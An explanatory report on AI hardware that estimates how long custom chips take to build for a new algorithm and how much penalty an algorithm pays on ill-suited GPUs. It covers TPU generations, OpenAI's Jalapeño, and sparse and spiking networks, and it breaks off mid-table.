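# How quickly custom silicon can be built for a new AI algorithm

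## What custom silicon is and how its timeline is counted

Custom silicon means chips that a company designs for one kind of workload rather than for general use. Such a chip is also called a custom chip or an application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC). The best-known custom chips in artificial intelligence (AI) are Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), which have run machine-learning applications in the company's data centres since 2015 (Jouppi, 2017, *Quantifying the performance of the TPU, our first machine learning chip*). In June, OpenAI (2026) presented a newer one, Jalapeño, for running large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

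Most of the work of training and running AI models is still done on graphics processing units (GPUs), which are programmable chips with thousands of parallel units. The term "accelerator" covers GPUs, TPUs and any other chip built mainly to speed up AI computation. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) puts the GPU share of accelerator revenue at roughly 80%.

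The dominance of GPUs matters to anyone who invents a new AI algorithm, because researchers work with the chips they can get. One line of argument, known as the hardware lottery, holds that ideas win partly because they happen to suit those chips. An algorithm could be better than today's methods in principle and still lose because GPUs run it slowly. The wait for suitable chips could plausibly be months or many years. Engineers can often rewrite software for existing chips, and Google put its first TPU into service 15 months after starting the design. However, *Coco* (2026), which describes an AI assistant for chip architects, points out that a single generation of data-centre accelerators commits billions of dollars years before deployment, and few companies will stake that much on an unproven algorithm.

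### Matrix multiplication and the chips that run it

A neural network stores what it has learned in numbers called weights. *An in-depth look at Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU)* (Sato and Young, 2017) breaks the work of one artificial neuron into three steps: multiply each input by a weight, add up the products, and pass the sum through a simple function, the activation function. A layer with three inputs and two neurons needs six multiplications, whose products are added in two groups of three. This is the same as multiplying a grid of six weights (a matrix) by a list of three inputs. In symbols, the output is f(Wx), where W is the matrix of weights, x is the list of inputs, and f is the activation function.

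Larger networks repeat this step many times. The six networks that Google surveyed in July 2016 had between 5 million and 100 million weights each, while Llama 3 70B, an open language model from Meta, has 70 billion. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, adds a mechanism called attention, which calculates how much each word in a text bears on the others. Attention is also mostly matrix multiplication. The model multiplies its input by weights to get three matrices Q, K and V, then computes softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V, where softmax turns scores into proportions and d is a scaling constant. *Mitigating the Bandwidth Wall via Data-Streaming System-Accelerator Co-Design* (2026) measured the running time of ViT-Base, a transformer that classifies images, and found that layers built on matrix multiplication account for 99% of it.

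Matrix multiplication is easy to speed up for two reasons. A chip can calculate every entry of the result at the same time, because no entry depends on another. The operation also does a lot of arithmetic for each number fetched from memory. Multiplying two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices takes about a billion multiplications on two million input numbers, so each input is used a thousand times. By contrast, multiplying two lists of numbers element by element and adding the results uses each input once. *All About Rooflines* (Austin, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a figure of half an operation per byte fetched for this second case, which leaves most of an accelerator's arithmetic units idle while they wait for data.

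GPUs are good at applying one operation to many pieces of data at once, which graphics, video rendering and simulations all require. Engineers originally built them to handle those jobs alongside a computer's main processor (the CPU), according to Google Cloud's history of the TPU. GPUs are also programmable, so software specifies which small storage slots (registers) the arithmetic units read, which operation they perform and where they put the answer. The registers and control circuits take up area and power that could have gone to arithmetic. The arithmetic itself uses little energy. *Architectures for the AI Era* (Jouppi, 2025) gives a figure of 0.03 picojoules for adding two 8-bit numbers on an older manufacturing process, and reports that control logic, on-chip memory and registers use most of the energy when a CPU multiplies matrices.

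Google's first TPU avoided most of that overhead with a systolic array, a grid of 256 by 256 simple units. Each unit multiplies, adds, and passes its numbers directly to its neighbours, so the chip reads a value once and uses it many times without storing it again. At 700 million cycles a second, the 65,536 units perform about 46 trillion multiply-and-add steps per second. The designers also replaced 32-bit arithmetic with 8-bit whole-number arithmetic, which needs much smaller circuits, and left out the caches and prediction circuits that general processors use. Control logic took up less than 2% of the chip.

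Sato and Young report that Google's TPU delivered 29 times the performance per watt of contemporary GPUs and 83 times that of contemporary CPUs. Jouppi had earlier given a rougher figure of an order of magnitude in *Google supercharges machine learning tasks with TPU custom chip* (2016). These are Google's own figures, and they cover only the running of trained networks. The advantage of custom chips on ordinary AI work has since shrunk because GPUs now have matrix units, which they lacked at the time. In *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), OpenAI reports that Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak throughput as Nvidia's Blackwell-generation systems on three language models.

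Giving up generality is a matter of degree. The first TPU had about a dozen high-level instructions and could run several families of neural network, and Jalapeño runs models from outside OpenAI. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) report in *OpenAI Jalapeño* that engineers showed them the video game Doom running on it during a visit to the laboratory. Designers of a custom chip therefore usually guess which operations will matter and give the chip's area to those, rather than building it for one algorithm. Austin and colleagues, in *How to Scale Your Model*, call this a bet on what algorithms will look like when the first chips arrive, often two to three years later. They add that the TPU would have been a costly mistake if neural networks had changed in a way it could not handle.

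### Training and inference

Training produces a model's weights. Software runs examples through the model, measures its errors, works backwards through the layers to find how each weight contributed, adjusts the weights slightly, and then repeats the process many times. Inference uses the finished model to answer a request. Both consist largely of matrix multiplication, but training also requires holding many intermediate results in memory and keeping hundreds or thousands of chips synchronized on one set of weights. Inference requests are independent of each other, so an operator can spread them over separate machines.

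For that reason a company's first AI chip is often an inference chip. The first TPU was one, and so is Jalapeño. In late 2014, while the factory was still making the first TPU, Google decided to build a training chip. According to Jouppi's 2025 slides, people thought such a chip would be too complicated. Google deployed the chip as TPU v2 in May 2017.

Inference on a language model has two phases. During prefill, the chip reads the whole prompt in parallel, and its arithmetic speed limits how fast it can go. During decode, it writes the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It must load the model's weights again for each token and uses them only once per load, so decode is limited by memory speed. Accelerators therefore carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory mounted beside the chip, which is scarce and slow to procure.

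Whether a chip is built for training or inference affects how long a new algorithm would be held back. A model has to be trained before it can be served, so a chip that makes only inference cheaper doesn't reduce the cost of training. If GPUs train an algorithm well but serve it badly, it needs only a new inference chip, which is easier to build than a training chip.

### The stages of a chip project

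A leading-edge chip goes through nine stages, roughly in this order:

1. Architecture: designers choose the chip's computing units, its memory and the paths between them, mostly by simulating the programs it will run.
2. Detailed design: engineers describe the chip's behaviour, clock tick by clock tick, in a specialised language; this description is the register-transfer level, or RTL.
3. Verification: engineers check the RTL against the specification, through simulation and sometimes mathematical proof.
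4. Layout: engineers and their software turn the RTL into a physical map of transistors and wires, and check its timing and power.
5. Tape-out: the company sends the finished design to the factory.
6. Fabrication: the factory builds the circuits layer by layer on wafers of silicon.
7. Packaging: an assembly plant cuts the wafers into chips and mounts each one on a base, in most large AI accelerators together with high-bandwidth memory.
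8. Bring-up: engineers test first silicon, the first physical chips to come back from the factory, and get real programs to run on it.
9. Volume deployment: the operator installs enough chips to carry a large share of its work.

In practice, the listed steps overlap and sometimes repeat. Verification runs alongside detailed design, and a timing problem in the layout can send engineers back to the RTL. *Design Conductor* (2026), a paper on an AI agent that designs processors, says the labour in many of the design steps is comparable to that of a major software project, and puts the cost of a single tape-out at up to tens of millions of dollars. A fault found after tape-out is expensive because the company must go through fabrication again to get a corrected version, or stepping. Companies also make new steppings to improve a chip. OpenAI ran its published Jalapeño tests on the first stepping,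 A0, while the factory was already making a second, B0, with about 25% better performance per watt. Google shipped the first silicon of its first TPU without changes.

Testing continues after bring-up. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) separates three activities that people often confuse. Engineers establish that the design works across the required programs, voltages and temperatures; the production line checks each manufactured chip for defects; and long stress tests show whether chips will last. A company can have a chip that runs impressive laboratory demonstrations well before it has one it can install by the thousand.

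### The hardware penalty

The hardware penalty is how many times more an algorithm costs to run on available chips than on chips designed for it. It varies in size and in how long it lasts.

The penalty for running a new algorithm on GPUs is the ratio of its cost there to its cost on chips designed for it. Suppose, with invented prices, that a job costs $6 on GPUs and would cost $2 on custom chips, a penalty of three. If the established method costs $4 on GPUs, the new algorithm is more expensive today but would be cheaper once its chips existed. If the established method costs $10, the new algorithm is already cheaper, and custom chips would only widen its lead. The penalty holds an algorithm back only when it is larger than the cost advantage the algorithm would have on its own chips.

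The measured size of custom silicon's advantage can vary a good deal with the unit used. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, compared Google's Ironwood TPU with Nvidia's B200 GPU on the same serving task. At one setting Ironwood produced about 5% more tokens per chip and 50% more tokens per dollar, but over most of the range it did not beat Nvidia's GPUs on raw speed. Some of the difference per dollar is commercial rather than technical. Shan and colleagues attribute part of Jalapeño's cost advantage to Broadcom, OpenAI's manufacturing partner, having a lower profit margin than Nvidia. They consider Nvidia's newer Rubin the fair comparison for Jalapeño, and find the two nearly equal in output per dollar. All these measurements concern transformers, which GPU makers have spent years accommodating, so they are of little use for estimating the penalty for an algorithm that GPUs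 handle badly.

The penalty for running a new algorithm on chips not suited to it is counted from when the algorithm has shown its worth until suitable chips are deployed in volume. Programmers can write better kernels, the small, highly tuned programs that carry out single operations on an accelerator, and GPU makers can add a feature to their next model. Either could remove much of the penalty before any custom chip arrives.

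### Where the clock starts and stops

Published chip timelines differ partly because the projects differ and partly because people count from different events. Figures for the same two chips can range from three weeks to nine years.

| Chip | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time | Figures or dates from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First TPU | Google first considers a chip for neural networks, 2006 | TPUs at work in data centres, 2015 | about 9 years | Sato and Young; Jouppi |
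| First TPU | Design begins | Deployment in data centres | 15 months | Sato and Young |
| First TPU | First tested silicon | Applications running at speed in data centres | 22 days | Jouppi |
| Jalapeño | First hiring, mid-2024 | Tape-out, November 2025 | about 16 months | Shan and colleagues |
| Jalapeño | Initial design | Tape-out | 9 months | OpenAI |
| Jalapeño | First hiring, mid-2024 | Most of the scheduled output, late 2027 | about 3½ years | Shan and colleagues |

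These figures don't contradict one another, but quoting one without its start and end points is misleading, and so is comparing one company's time to tape-out with another's time to deployment. In its announcement of Jalapeño, OpenAI describes the same nine months both as initial design to tape-out and as "design to production", although the company was still qualifying the chip for production in August 2026.

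"Deployment" is also an imprecise term. According to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026), Google could not use a TPU v3 supercomputer until it had installed and tested all 1,024 chips and every cable. From TPU v4 onwards, optical switches between the racks let each block of 64 chips start work as soon as it was ready. First deployment therefore came earlier in the machine's construction, but the date of the last chip still depended on deliveries.

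The choice of endpoint also changes the percentage of time that a process improvement saves. In Wang's illustrative calculation, which uses invented inputs, the same set of faster tools shortens work on a reusable block of circuitry by 45% if the project ends with an approved design, and a whole ASIC project by 32% if it ends with a chip that has passed its tests. The ASIC project gains less because it includes factory time, which better design software barely reduces. The effect holds for any tool that speeds up design more than manufacturing.

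This report therefore states where each duration starts (the idea, hiring or the start of design) and where it ends (tape-out, first silicon, first deployment or volume deployment). Time to tape-out is the right measure for judging a design team. The hardware penalty has to be measured from an earlier start to a later end, and it includes the time a company takes to decide to build a chip. Google considered a chip for neural networks in 2006 but did not treat it as urgent until 2013, when it realised that growing demand for neural networks could force it to double its number of data centres. It then designed, built and deployed the chip in 15 months.

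## Why a new algorithm can run badly on GPUs, and how badly

The hardware penalty depends largely on utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that a program reaches. A well-tuned program for multiplying large matrices can reach more than half of a GPU's peak. Some other programs reach 1% or less, and a new algorithm with such low utilisation can lose most of the speed it gains by doing less arithmetic.

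### What a GPU needs to run near its peak

The Nvidia H100, the GPU used for several of the measurements below, has two main kinds of arithmetic unit: tensor cores, which multiply blocks of matrices, and CUDA cores, which can carry out almost any operation. According to *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), the tensor cores can perform about 989 trillion half-precision operations per second and the rest of the chip about 60 trillion. A program that cannot use the tensor cores can therefore reach at most about 6% of the chip's peak speed.

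Gao and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, describe how a fast kernel multiplies dense matrices, meaning matrices with few or no zeros, on recent Nvidia GPUs:

1. A dedicated copying unit moves a tile, which is a rectangular block of neighbouring numbers, from high-bandwidth memory to fast memory on the chip.
2. The tensor cores multiply tiles of up to 128 by 256 numbers.
3. The kernel applies any last step, such as the activation function, and writes the result back to high-bandwidth memory.

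The copying overlaps with the arithmetic, so the next tile is usually ready when the tensor cores finish the current one. This requires tiles full of useful numbers, memory addresses that are known in advance, and enough independent work to occupy thousands of units. The chip must also reuse each number many times after fetching it.

Irregular memory access breaks the second of these conditions. GPU threads run in groups of 32, called warps. When the threads of a warp read neighbouring addresses, the GPU can combine their reads into one, but scattered addresses need many separate reads. Simulations of brain circuits have this problem because each neuron sends signals to thousands of others, whose data may lie anywhere in memory. Each arriving signal often requires only a single addition. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann,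 Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the running time of such simulations to cores waiting for data.

Unstructured sparsity means zeros that may fall anywhere in a matrix. Multiplying by zero is wasted work, but a warp applies the same instruction to all 32 of its numbers, so it can skip the work only if all 32 are zero. If one value in ten is nonzero and the nonzeros fall at random, the chance of that is 0.9³², or about 3.4% (Qin, 2026, *Collapse or Preserve*). Skipping the all-zero groups would speed up the program by less than 4% even if checking for zeros took no time. The program also has to store the position of every nonzero value. When half of a matrix is zero, the positions can take up as much memory as the values (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models*).

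A GPU has little to do in parallel when an algorithm contains a long chain of steps that each depend on the one before. In *SymbolicLight V1* (Liu, 2026), a language model partly inspired by the brain, the first stage updates a set of running totals once per token, each time from the previous result. A text of 1,000 tokens therefore needs 1,000 updates in order, however many processing units the GPU has. Programmers can sometimes restructure such a chain. *Bullet Trains* (2026) does so for a related kind of network and reports faster training than with code that handles events one at a time. Running many independent sequences in parallel also helps, if the task has them.

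With smaller batches, a GPU reuses the data it fetches fewer times. As Tasou, Mpakos and colleagues explain in *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025), a layer that processes one input at a time multiplies its weights by a single list of numbers (a vector) rather than by a matrix. It therefore uses each weight once per fetch, compared with 32 times for a batch of 32. An algorithm that has to learn from one example at a time, or answer each request immediately, may not be able to use larger batches.

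The losses from these problems multiply. A program that can use only the CUDA cores is limited to about 6% of the H100's peak. If irregular memory access also leaves those cores idle five-sixths of the time, the program runs at about 1% of peak.

### Calculating the penalty

The running time of a program can be written as:

time = operations / (peak speed × utilisation)

This example uses invented numbers. A dense layer needs 10¹² operations, and a GPU with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second runs it at 60% utilisation. A sparse version needs only 1% of the operations but runs at 1% utilisation. The last row assumes a chip with the same price and peak speed as the GPU that runs the sparse version at 60% utilisation.

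| Version | Chip | Operations | Utilisation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | GPU | 10¹² | 60% | 1.67 ms |
| Sparse | GPU | 10¹⁰ | 1% | 1 ms |
| Sparse | Designed for it | 10¹⁰ | 60% | 0.017 ms |

The algorithm needs 100 times less arithmetic but runs only 1.7 times faster on the GPU. The hardware penalty, which is the ratio of the last two rows, is 60-fold.

In this example the sparse version is still faster on the GPU, so people could adopt it before anyone built a chip for it. If its utilisation were below 0.6%, it would be slower than the dense version, and researchers who tried it might reasonably conclude that it didn't work. Real sparse kernels can be close to that threshold. Gao and colleagues found that sparse multiplication on the CUDA cores beat dense multiplication on the tensor cores only when fewer than 1% of the weights were nonzero. If the dense kernel runs at 60% of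 peak, breaking even at 1% density means the sparse kernel reaches about 0.6% of peak.

The 60-fold figure depends heavily on the last row of the table, which describes a chip that may be impossible to build. Utilisation measured on a GPU gives an upper estimate of the penalty, and the true penalty depends on the best chip engineers could make.

### Weight-sparse transformers

Gao and colleagues trained transformers in which most weights are zero to make the models easier to understand, since a neuron with only a few connections is easier to trace than one with thousands. They used a design similar to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and trained it on Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually increasing the proportion of zeros over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000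 was nonzero.

The resulting models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation for training and inference than dense models of comparable capability. This is far more than the hardware penalty alone, because the training method also adds to it. Many neurons stopped contributing during training, and the method explores the possible patterns of zeros inefficiently. The researchers also did not train with sparse kernels, because the kernels did not suit their training code and they wanted to keep that code easy to change.

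Sparse kernels would not have removed all the waste. To calculate how each weight should change during training, the GPU multiplies two dense matrices and gets a result for every weight, including those that are currently zero. The algorithm needs these results to decide which weights to keep. Adam, the standard method for updating weights, also stores running averages for every weight, and discarding most of them made training noticeably worse. Gao and colleagues think further research could solve these problems. Until then, a chip that skipped every zero weight would still spend much of its time on dense arithmetic.

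Gao and colleagues also argue that weight-sparse models can never match dense ones in kernel efficiency on any hardware. A chip for dense models, such as one with a systolic array, can move numbers in tiles and over short wires. A sparse chip that moved tiles would waste most of its memory bandwidth on zeros, so it has to send each weight individually from memory to the unit that needs it. Since that unit could be anywhere on the chip, the chip needs wiring from any location to any other, which takes up area that a dense chip would use for arithmetic.

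The argument is plausible, but it includes no estimate of how much area the wiring would take. It also concerns the efficiency of each operation rather than of the whole job. A chip with a tenth of the arithmetic per unit of area would still be more efficient overall if its algorithm needed a hundredth of the operations. Cerebras, for example, sells chips designed to skip individual zeros.

If the argument is right, the hardware penalty is smaller. Suppose the sparse chip in the example above could fit only a sixth as much arithmetic as the GPU. It would then take 0.1 ms instead of 0.017 ms, and the penalty would fall from 60-fold to 10-fold. The other factor of six would come from the algorithm itself, so better chips would not remove it.

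### How much better kernels can recover

In 2026, two research groups published faster GPU kernels for unstructured sparsity. The kernels ran on chips already on sale, but the speedups were small compared with the arithmetic that sparsity could save.

The first group, from Sakana AI and Nvidia, worked on activations, the values that pass between a network's layers, rather than on weights. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues, 2026), they added a small penalty during training that pushes activations towards zero. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, this left an average of 29 nonzero activations out of the 5,632 inside each feedforward block (the part of a transformer that processes each token separately), with almost no loss of accuracy.

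Earlier sparse formats pack the nonzero values of a whole row together. Dense kernels calculate the output in tiles that each cover only part of a row, so packing needed a separate pass over the data, which used up much of the time that sparsity saved. Cetin and colleagues instead pack the nonzero values within each tile, which the kernel can do before the results leave the chip. A second kernel then loads only the weights that correspond to nonzero activations.

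They tested models of four sizes on H100 GPUs:

| Weights in model | Change in inference speed | Change in energy per token | Change in training speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | +17.0% | −11.8% | −1.5% |
| 1 billion | +18.1% | −14.6% | +7.1% |
| 1.5 billion | +18.8% | −15.0% | +11.6% |
| 2 billion | +20.5% | −17.0% | +21.9% |

The 2-billion-weight sparse model trained with a larger batch per GPU than its dense counterpart, which probably explains part of the last training figure.

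These speedups are small for a network in which over 99% of the feedforward activations are zero. One reason is that the GPU has to do one of the feedforward block's three matrix multiplications in full to find out which activations are zero. Attention also remains dense. Cetin and colleagues say feedforward blocks account for over 80% of the arithmetic in larger models, so removing two of their three multiplications would roughly halve the total and at best double the speed. The measured gain is about a fifth. Much of the remaining shortfall probably comes from the second kernel, which runs on the slower CUDA cores. Pushing more activations to zero raised the speedup in the 1.5-billion-weight model to 25.5% but lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points.

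Lu and colleagues worked on a harder case, in which only half of the weights are zero. Developers can reach that level by pruning, which removes the least important weights from a finished model, but removing much more than half damages a language model. With one pruning method, removing half of the weights in Meta's Llama 7B raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 5.47 to 6.88, and removing 70% raised it to 68.8. When the half removed had to follow the regular two-in-four pattern that Nvidia's tensor cores can skip, perplexity rose to 11.3, which explains the interest in irregular zeros.

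Before this work, no kernel could multiply such half-empty matrices faster than a dense kernel on GPUs with high-bandwidth memory. Lu and colleagues split the matrix into three parts. The first holds the nonzero weights that already fit the two-in-four pattern. The second holds the surplus, about 18% of the nonzero weights. They move these into empty slots elsewhere in the pattern and keep a compact record of where each one came from. The CUDA cores use this record to put the weights back in place while the tensor cores work on the previous tile. The third part, usually under 1% of the weights, goes directly to the CUDA cores.

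During decode on an H100, this kernel was faster than dense multiplication at batch sizes of 16 and 32. It was on average 3.9 times as fast as Sputnik, a sparse-kernel library from 2020, and up to 1.6 times as fast as SpInfer, from 2025. These comparisons suggest that software for an unusual operation can take years of work to become competitive. In end-to-end tests with a 30-billion-weight model, throughput was up to 41% higher than with FlashLLM, an earlier sparse system, but Lu and colleagues do not give the corresponding gain over a dense model.

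Their kernel is still slower than a dense one during prefill, when the input matrix is large and arithmetic rather than memory limits the speed. So the same sparse model can be faster or slower than a dense one depending on the batch. Cetin and colleagues point out that many speedups reported in older work came from multiplying a matrix by a single vector, a task in which the dense kernel is also slow.

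Both kernels depend on detailed knowledge of recent Nvidia hardware. Qin found this kind of programming difficult when a custom sparse kernel for an Apple GPU ran about 100 times slower than Apple's own dense one. AI may make it easier, and OpenAI already uses AI to write kernels for Jalapeño. Tasou and colleagues think the potential of sparsity is still largely untapped in production systems, partly because few performance engineers work on it.

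### Spiking networks on GPUs

Spiking neural networks imitate how biological neurons communicate. Each artificial neuron keeps a decaying total of its inputs and outputs a 1 (a spike) when the total passes a threshold and a 0 otherwise. Most values are zero, each neuron's state depends on its previous state, and in models of real brains the connections are irregular. Spiking networks can therefore have all the problems described above.

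Liu compared a 194-million-weight model that uses spikes in some of its layers with a GPT-2 model of similar size on the same GPU, an older Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti. The spiking model generated 22.8 tokens per second and GPT-2 generated 91.5. By rough estimates, the spiking model used 2,848 millijoules per token and GPT-2 used 905. About 90% of the spike values sampled in the first stage were zero, but the software used dense kernels and skipped none of them. Unfinished software explains part of the fourfold speed gap. The test also ran two different algorithms on one chip, so it does not measure the hardware penalty.

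Qin tried five ways to speed up a spiking image classifier on an Apple M3 Max by exploiting its zeros. Two gave small speedups, of 1.28 and 1.4 times, but neither came from skipping zeros. The other three were slower than dense code. Qin then combined the spikes from up to 16 consecutive time steps and processed them in one dense operation instead, which made training on handwritten digits 13.8 times faster and slightly more accurate. The speedup on an Nvidia V100 was 11-fold. Combining steps works here because each time step in that data is another noisy sample of the same picture. On recordings of hand gestures, where the order of events matters, combining just two steps at a time reduced accuracy from 96.3% to 91.3%. A version that kept the time steps separate reached 95.1%, but was only 1.2 times as fast as the original.

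Zeros in the connections are easier to use than zeros in the spikes because they stay in the same place for longer. GeNN, a GPU simulator for spiking networks, stores a list of each neuron's targets instead of a full matrix, and arranges the lists so that the threads of a warp read neighbouring addresses. In *A flexible framework for structural plasticity in GPU-accelerated sparse spiking neural networks* (2025), Knight, Senk and Nowotny used GeNN to train networks with 90 times fewer connections than comparable dense ones. The sparse networks were as accurate and trained about 10 times faster. If the amount of arithmetic is roughly proportional to the number of connections, the speedup was about nine times smaller than the reduction in arithmetic, compared with a 60-fold loss in the example above.

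Measuring the hardware penalty requires running the same network on a GPU and on a better-suited chip. Schöfmann and colleagues ran a standard model of one square millimetre of brain cortex, with about 77,000 neurons and 300 million connections, on IPUs. These are commercial AI accelerators from Graphcore that place memory beside each core on the chip. The team compared the result with the best published figures for other hardware.

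| Hardware | Speed relative to a real brain | Energy per synaptic event (microjoules) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 SpiNNaker boards, built for brain simulation | 1.0 | 0.601 |
| 2 computers with AMD server CPUs | 1.9 | 0.48 |
| 1 Nvidia RTX 4090 GPU | 3.7 | 0.074 |
| 35 FPGA boards (chips with rewirable circuits) | 20 | 0.048 |
| 4 Graphcore IPUs | 22.7 | 0.013 |

The four IPUs together were about six times as fast as the GPU, or about 1.5 times as fast per chip, and used a little under a fifth of the energy per event. The GPU figure dates from 2023, and the energy figures do not all cover the same components. Using eight IPUs instead of four slowed the simulation to at best 15.6 times the speed of a real brain, because it depends more on fast access to local data than on the amount of arithmetic available.

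SpiNNaker is the slowest system in the table even though its designers built it for this type of network. It is an old chip, and performance on this benchmark largely follows improvements in manufacturing. The design also assumed time steps of 1 millisecond, while the cortex model needs steps of 0.1 milliseconds. At first it ran 20 times slower than real time, and researchers reached real time only by rearranging the work for this specific model. A custom chip can therefore also run slowly when an algorithm differs slightly from the one its designers expected.

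SpiNNaker2, its successor, shows how much an energy comparison can depend on what is counted. *The SpiNNaker2 chip* (2026) reports results for training a spiking network to recognise spoken keywords. An Nvidia V100 took just under two hours with batches of 100 examples. SpiNNaker2 took 500 hours, processing one example at a time on 12 of its 152 processing elements. The published energy figures are 419 kilojoules for the GPU and 52 for SpiNNaker2, an eightfold advantage. These figures include only part of each chip's idle power, in proportion to how much of the chip was in use. Including all of it raises them to about 646 and 525 kilojoules, which removes most of the advantage. SpiNNaker2 would probably do better with larger batches, which the researchers expect to speed up training significantly.

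The largest energy advantage comes from *SpikON* (2026), which proposes a chip for spiking networks that learn continuously from incoming data. Its new training algorithm alone raised throughput 1.7-fold on an Apple M4 GPU. Moving the algorithm to the proposed chip brought the total gain to 7.2-fold, so the better-suited hardware contributed a further factor of about four. Compared with an Nvidia A40, a server GPU, the chip had 1.4 times the throughput and 42.7 times the energy efficiency on average. The A40 was almost three times faster on recordings of hand gestures, because the input images were larger than the chip could process in parallel. The chip was still 14.4 times more energy-efficient on that task.

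## How much algorithmic change existing accelerators absorb

Sparse and spiking networks are hard cases, but many new algorithms are closer to what accelerators already run, and some need no new chip. Google, for example, has kept one basic design for its TPU training chips since 2017 while the models running on them changed almost completely, although sceptics had warned that a chip tailored to existing neural networks would soon be out of date. In their June 2026 retrospective on five generations of these chips, Jouppi and colleagues put the time to design, fabricate and deploy an accelerator at two to three years, though Google's first TPU took only 15 months from design to deployment.

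To cope with algorithmic change, designers place programmable units beside the matrix engine, rely on a compiler to translate new models for the chip, and devote small areas of silicon to features that may prove useless.

### Forecasting two to six years ahead

Jeff Dean, Google's chief AI scientist, said in Latent Space's podcast interview *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier* that a chip design started today might take two years to reach a data centre and then has to stay useful for another three to five. Google's designers therefore try to predict which computations people will want to run two to six years from now. TeamDay's profile *Jeff Dean* quotes him as saying 2.5 to 6 years. According to *Google AI Chief Jeff Dean's ML System Architecture Blueprint* (2018), Dean and the computer architect David Patterson advised engineers to look at least five years ahead, allowing two years for design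 and three for use.

The horizon may be longer, because Jouppi and colleagues spread a TPU's manufacturing emissions over a working life of six years. A chip that takes two or three years to deploy could therefore still be running eight or nine years after its design began. Faster design would shorten only the first part of that period. DIGITIMES, a trade newspaper, reported in 2025 that Google hoped to use AI tools to cut chip development to six to nine months, but the finished chip would still have to earn back its cost over several years of use.

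In 2021 Google's TPU designers published ten lessons from their first three generations of chips. One is that neural networks' memory and computation needs grow about 1.5-fold each year, so architects should leave room for growth. At that rate, demand rises 7.6-fold in five years even if the algorithms stay the same. Another lesson is that workloads change with each breakthrough in the field, so an inference chip has to be programmable.

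Dean told Latent Space that Google sometimes adds a speculative feature that takes up very little of the chip. If the feature succeeds, some operation might run ten times as fast, and if it fails, Google has wasted a small piece of silicon. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a feature takes 2% of the chip's area, which slows every program by about 2%, and makes one operation ten times faster. A new algorithm that spends half its time on that operation would then need 45% less time. If the algorithm took over the whole workload, the feature would break even with only about a 4% chance of success. If the algorithm reached a quarter of the workload, the break-even chance would be about 18%. A feature that took 30% of the chip would need a 67% chance even if the algorithm took over the whole workload. Dean said Google runs careful machine-learning experiments before making large changes.

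Designers can sometimes fit a small hardware change into the next TPU, but a bigger one usually has to wait for the TPU after that, because the next chip's design is already well advanced. Going by deployment dates, two generations of Google's training TPUs, up to Ironwood, took four or five years. An algorithm that needs a substantial change would wait roughly that long if it appeared just as a new chip shipped, and less if it appeared later in the cycle.

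Google also changes its models to suit its chips. *TPU v4* (2023), a paper by Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues on the fourth-generation chip, describes one of Google's recommendation models that left part of the chip idle for about 25% of the running time. An automated search over model designs moved work from the busy units to the idle ones, which made the model more than 10% faster. According to the paper, a team of more than ten experts used to need about half a year to achieve such a gain. So when an accelerator appears to absorb a new model, engineers may have altered the model to fit it.

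### One block diagram since 2017

The block diagram of TPU v2 still describes every Google training chip up to Ironwood, the seventh generation. Each chip has two TensorCores, which do the dense arithmetic, and each TensorCore works roughly as follows:

1. A scalar unit reads one long instruction that contains separate commands for the core's other units, and passes those commands on.
2. A copying unit moves data from high-bandwidth memory to fast memory on the chip.
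3. Matrix units, which are systolic arrays like the one in the first TPU, multiply the data by the weights.
4. A programmable vector unit does everything else, such as activation functions, softmax and conversions between number formats.

The chip also has links to its neighbours and a few SparseCores, which handle irregular memory access. Google has mostly changed the number and size of these parts:

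| Chip | Year | Matrix units | SparseCores | Peak speed, 16-bit (trillion operations per second) | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | Chips per supercomputer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v2 | 2017 | 2 of 128×128 | 2 | 46 | 700 | 256 |
| TPU v3 | 2018 | 4 of 128×128 | 2 | 123 | 900 | 1,024 |
| TPU v4 | 2021 | 8 of 128×128 | 4 | 275 | 1,200 | 4,096 |
| TPU v5p | 2023 | 8 of 128×128 | 4 | 459 | 2,765 | 8,960 |
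| Ironwood | 2025 | 4 of 256×256 | 4 | 2,307 | 7,300 | 9,216 |

The 2023 paper gives 2020 as the year TPU v4 entered production. The sixth generation, Trillium, is missing because Google aimed it at inference.

The vector unit handles most operations that the chip's designers didn't foresee. In TPU v2, each lane of this unit had two arithmetic units, each limited to certain operations, while Ironwood has four general-purpose ones per lane. A new activation function can therefore be added in software, without a new circuit.

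That software comes from Google's compiler, XLA, which translates a model into a graph of operations, fuses neighbouring operations to reduce trips through memory, and produces instructions for a particular TPU. Because XLA can recompile every model for each new chip, Google doesn't have to keep old instructions working, and it has widened the instruction format from one generation to the next. Developers who need finer control can write their own kernels in a language called Pallas. One of Google's recommendation models went through 43 versions between 2017 and 2022, about one every six weeks, which is faster than anyone could have designed new chips for it. It ran on all five TPU products of that period while its weights grew 4.2-fold.

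### How transformers took over

Google has published the mix of models on its TPUs several times. The 2023 paper gives these shares of TPU use:

| Model type | July 2016 (TPU v1, inference) | April 2019 (TPU v3, both) | February 2020 (TPU v4 Lite, inference) | October 2022 (TPU v4, training) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple layered networks and recommendation models | 61% | 27% | 25% | 24% |
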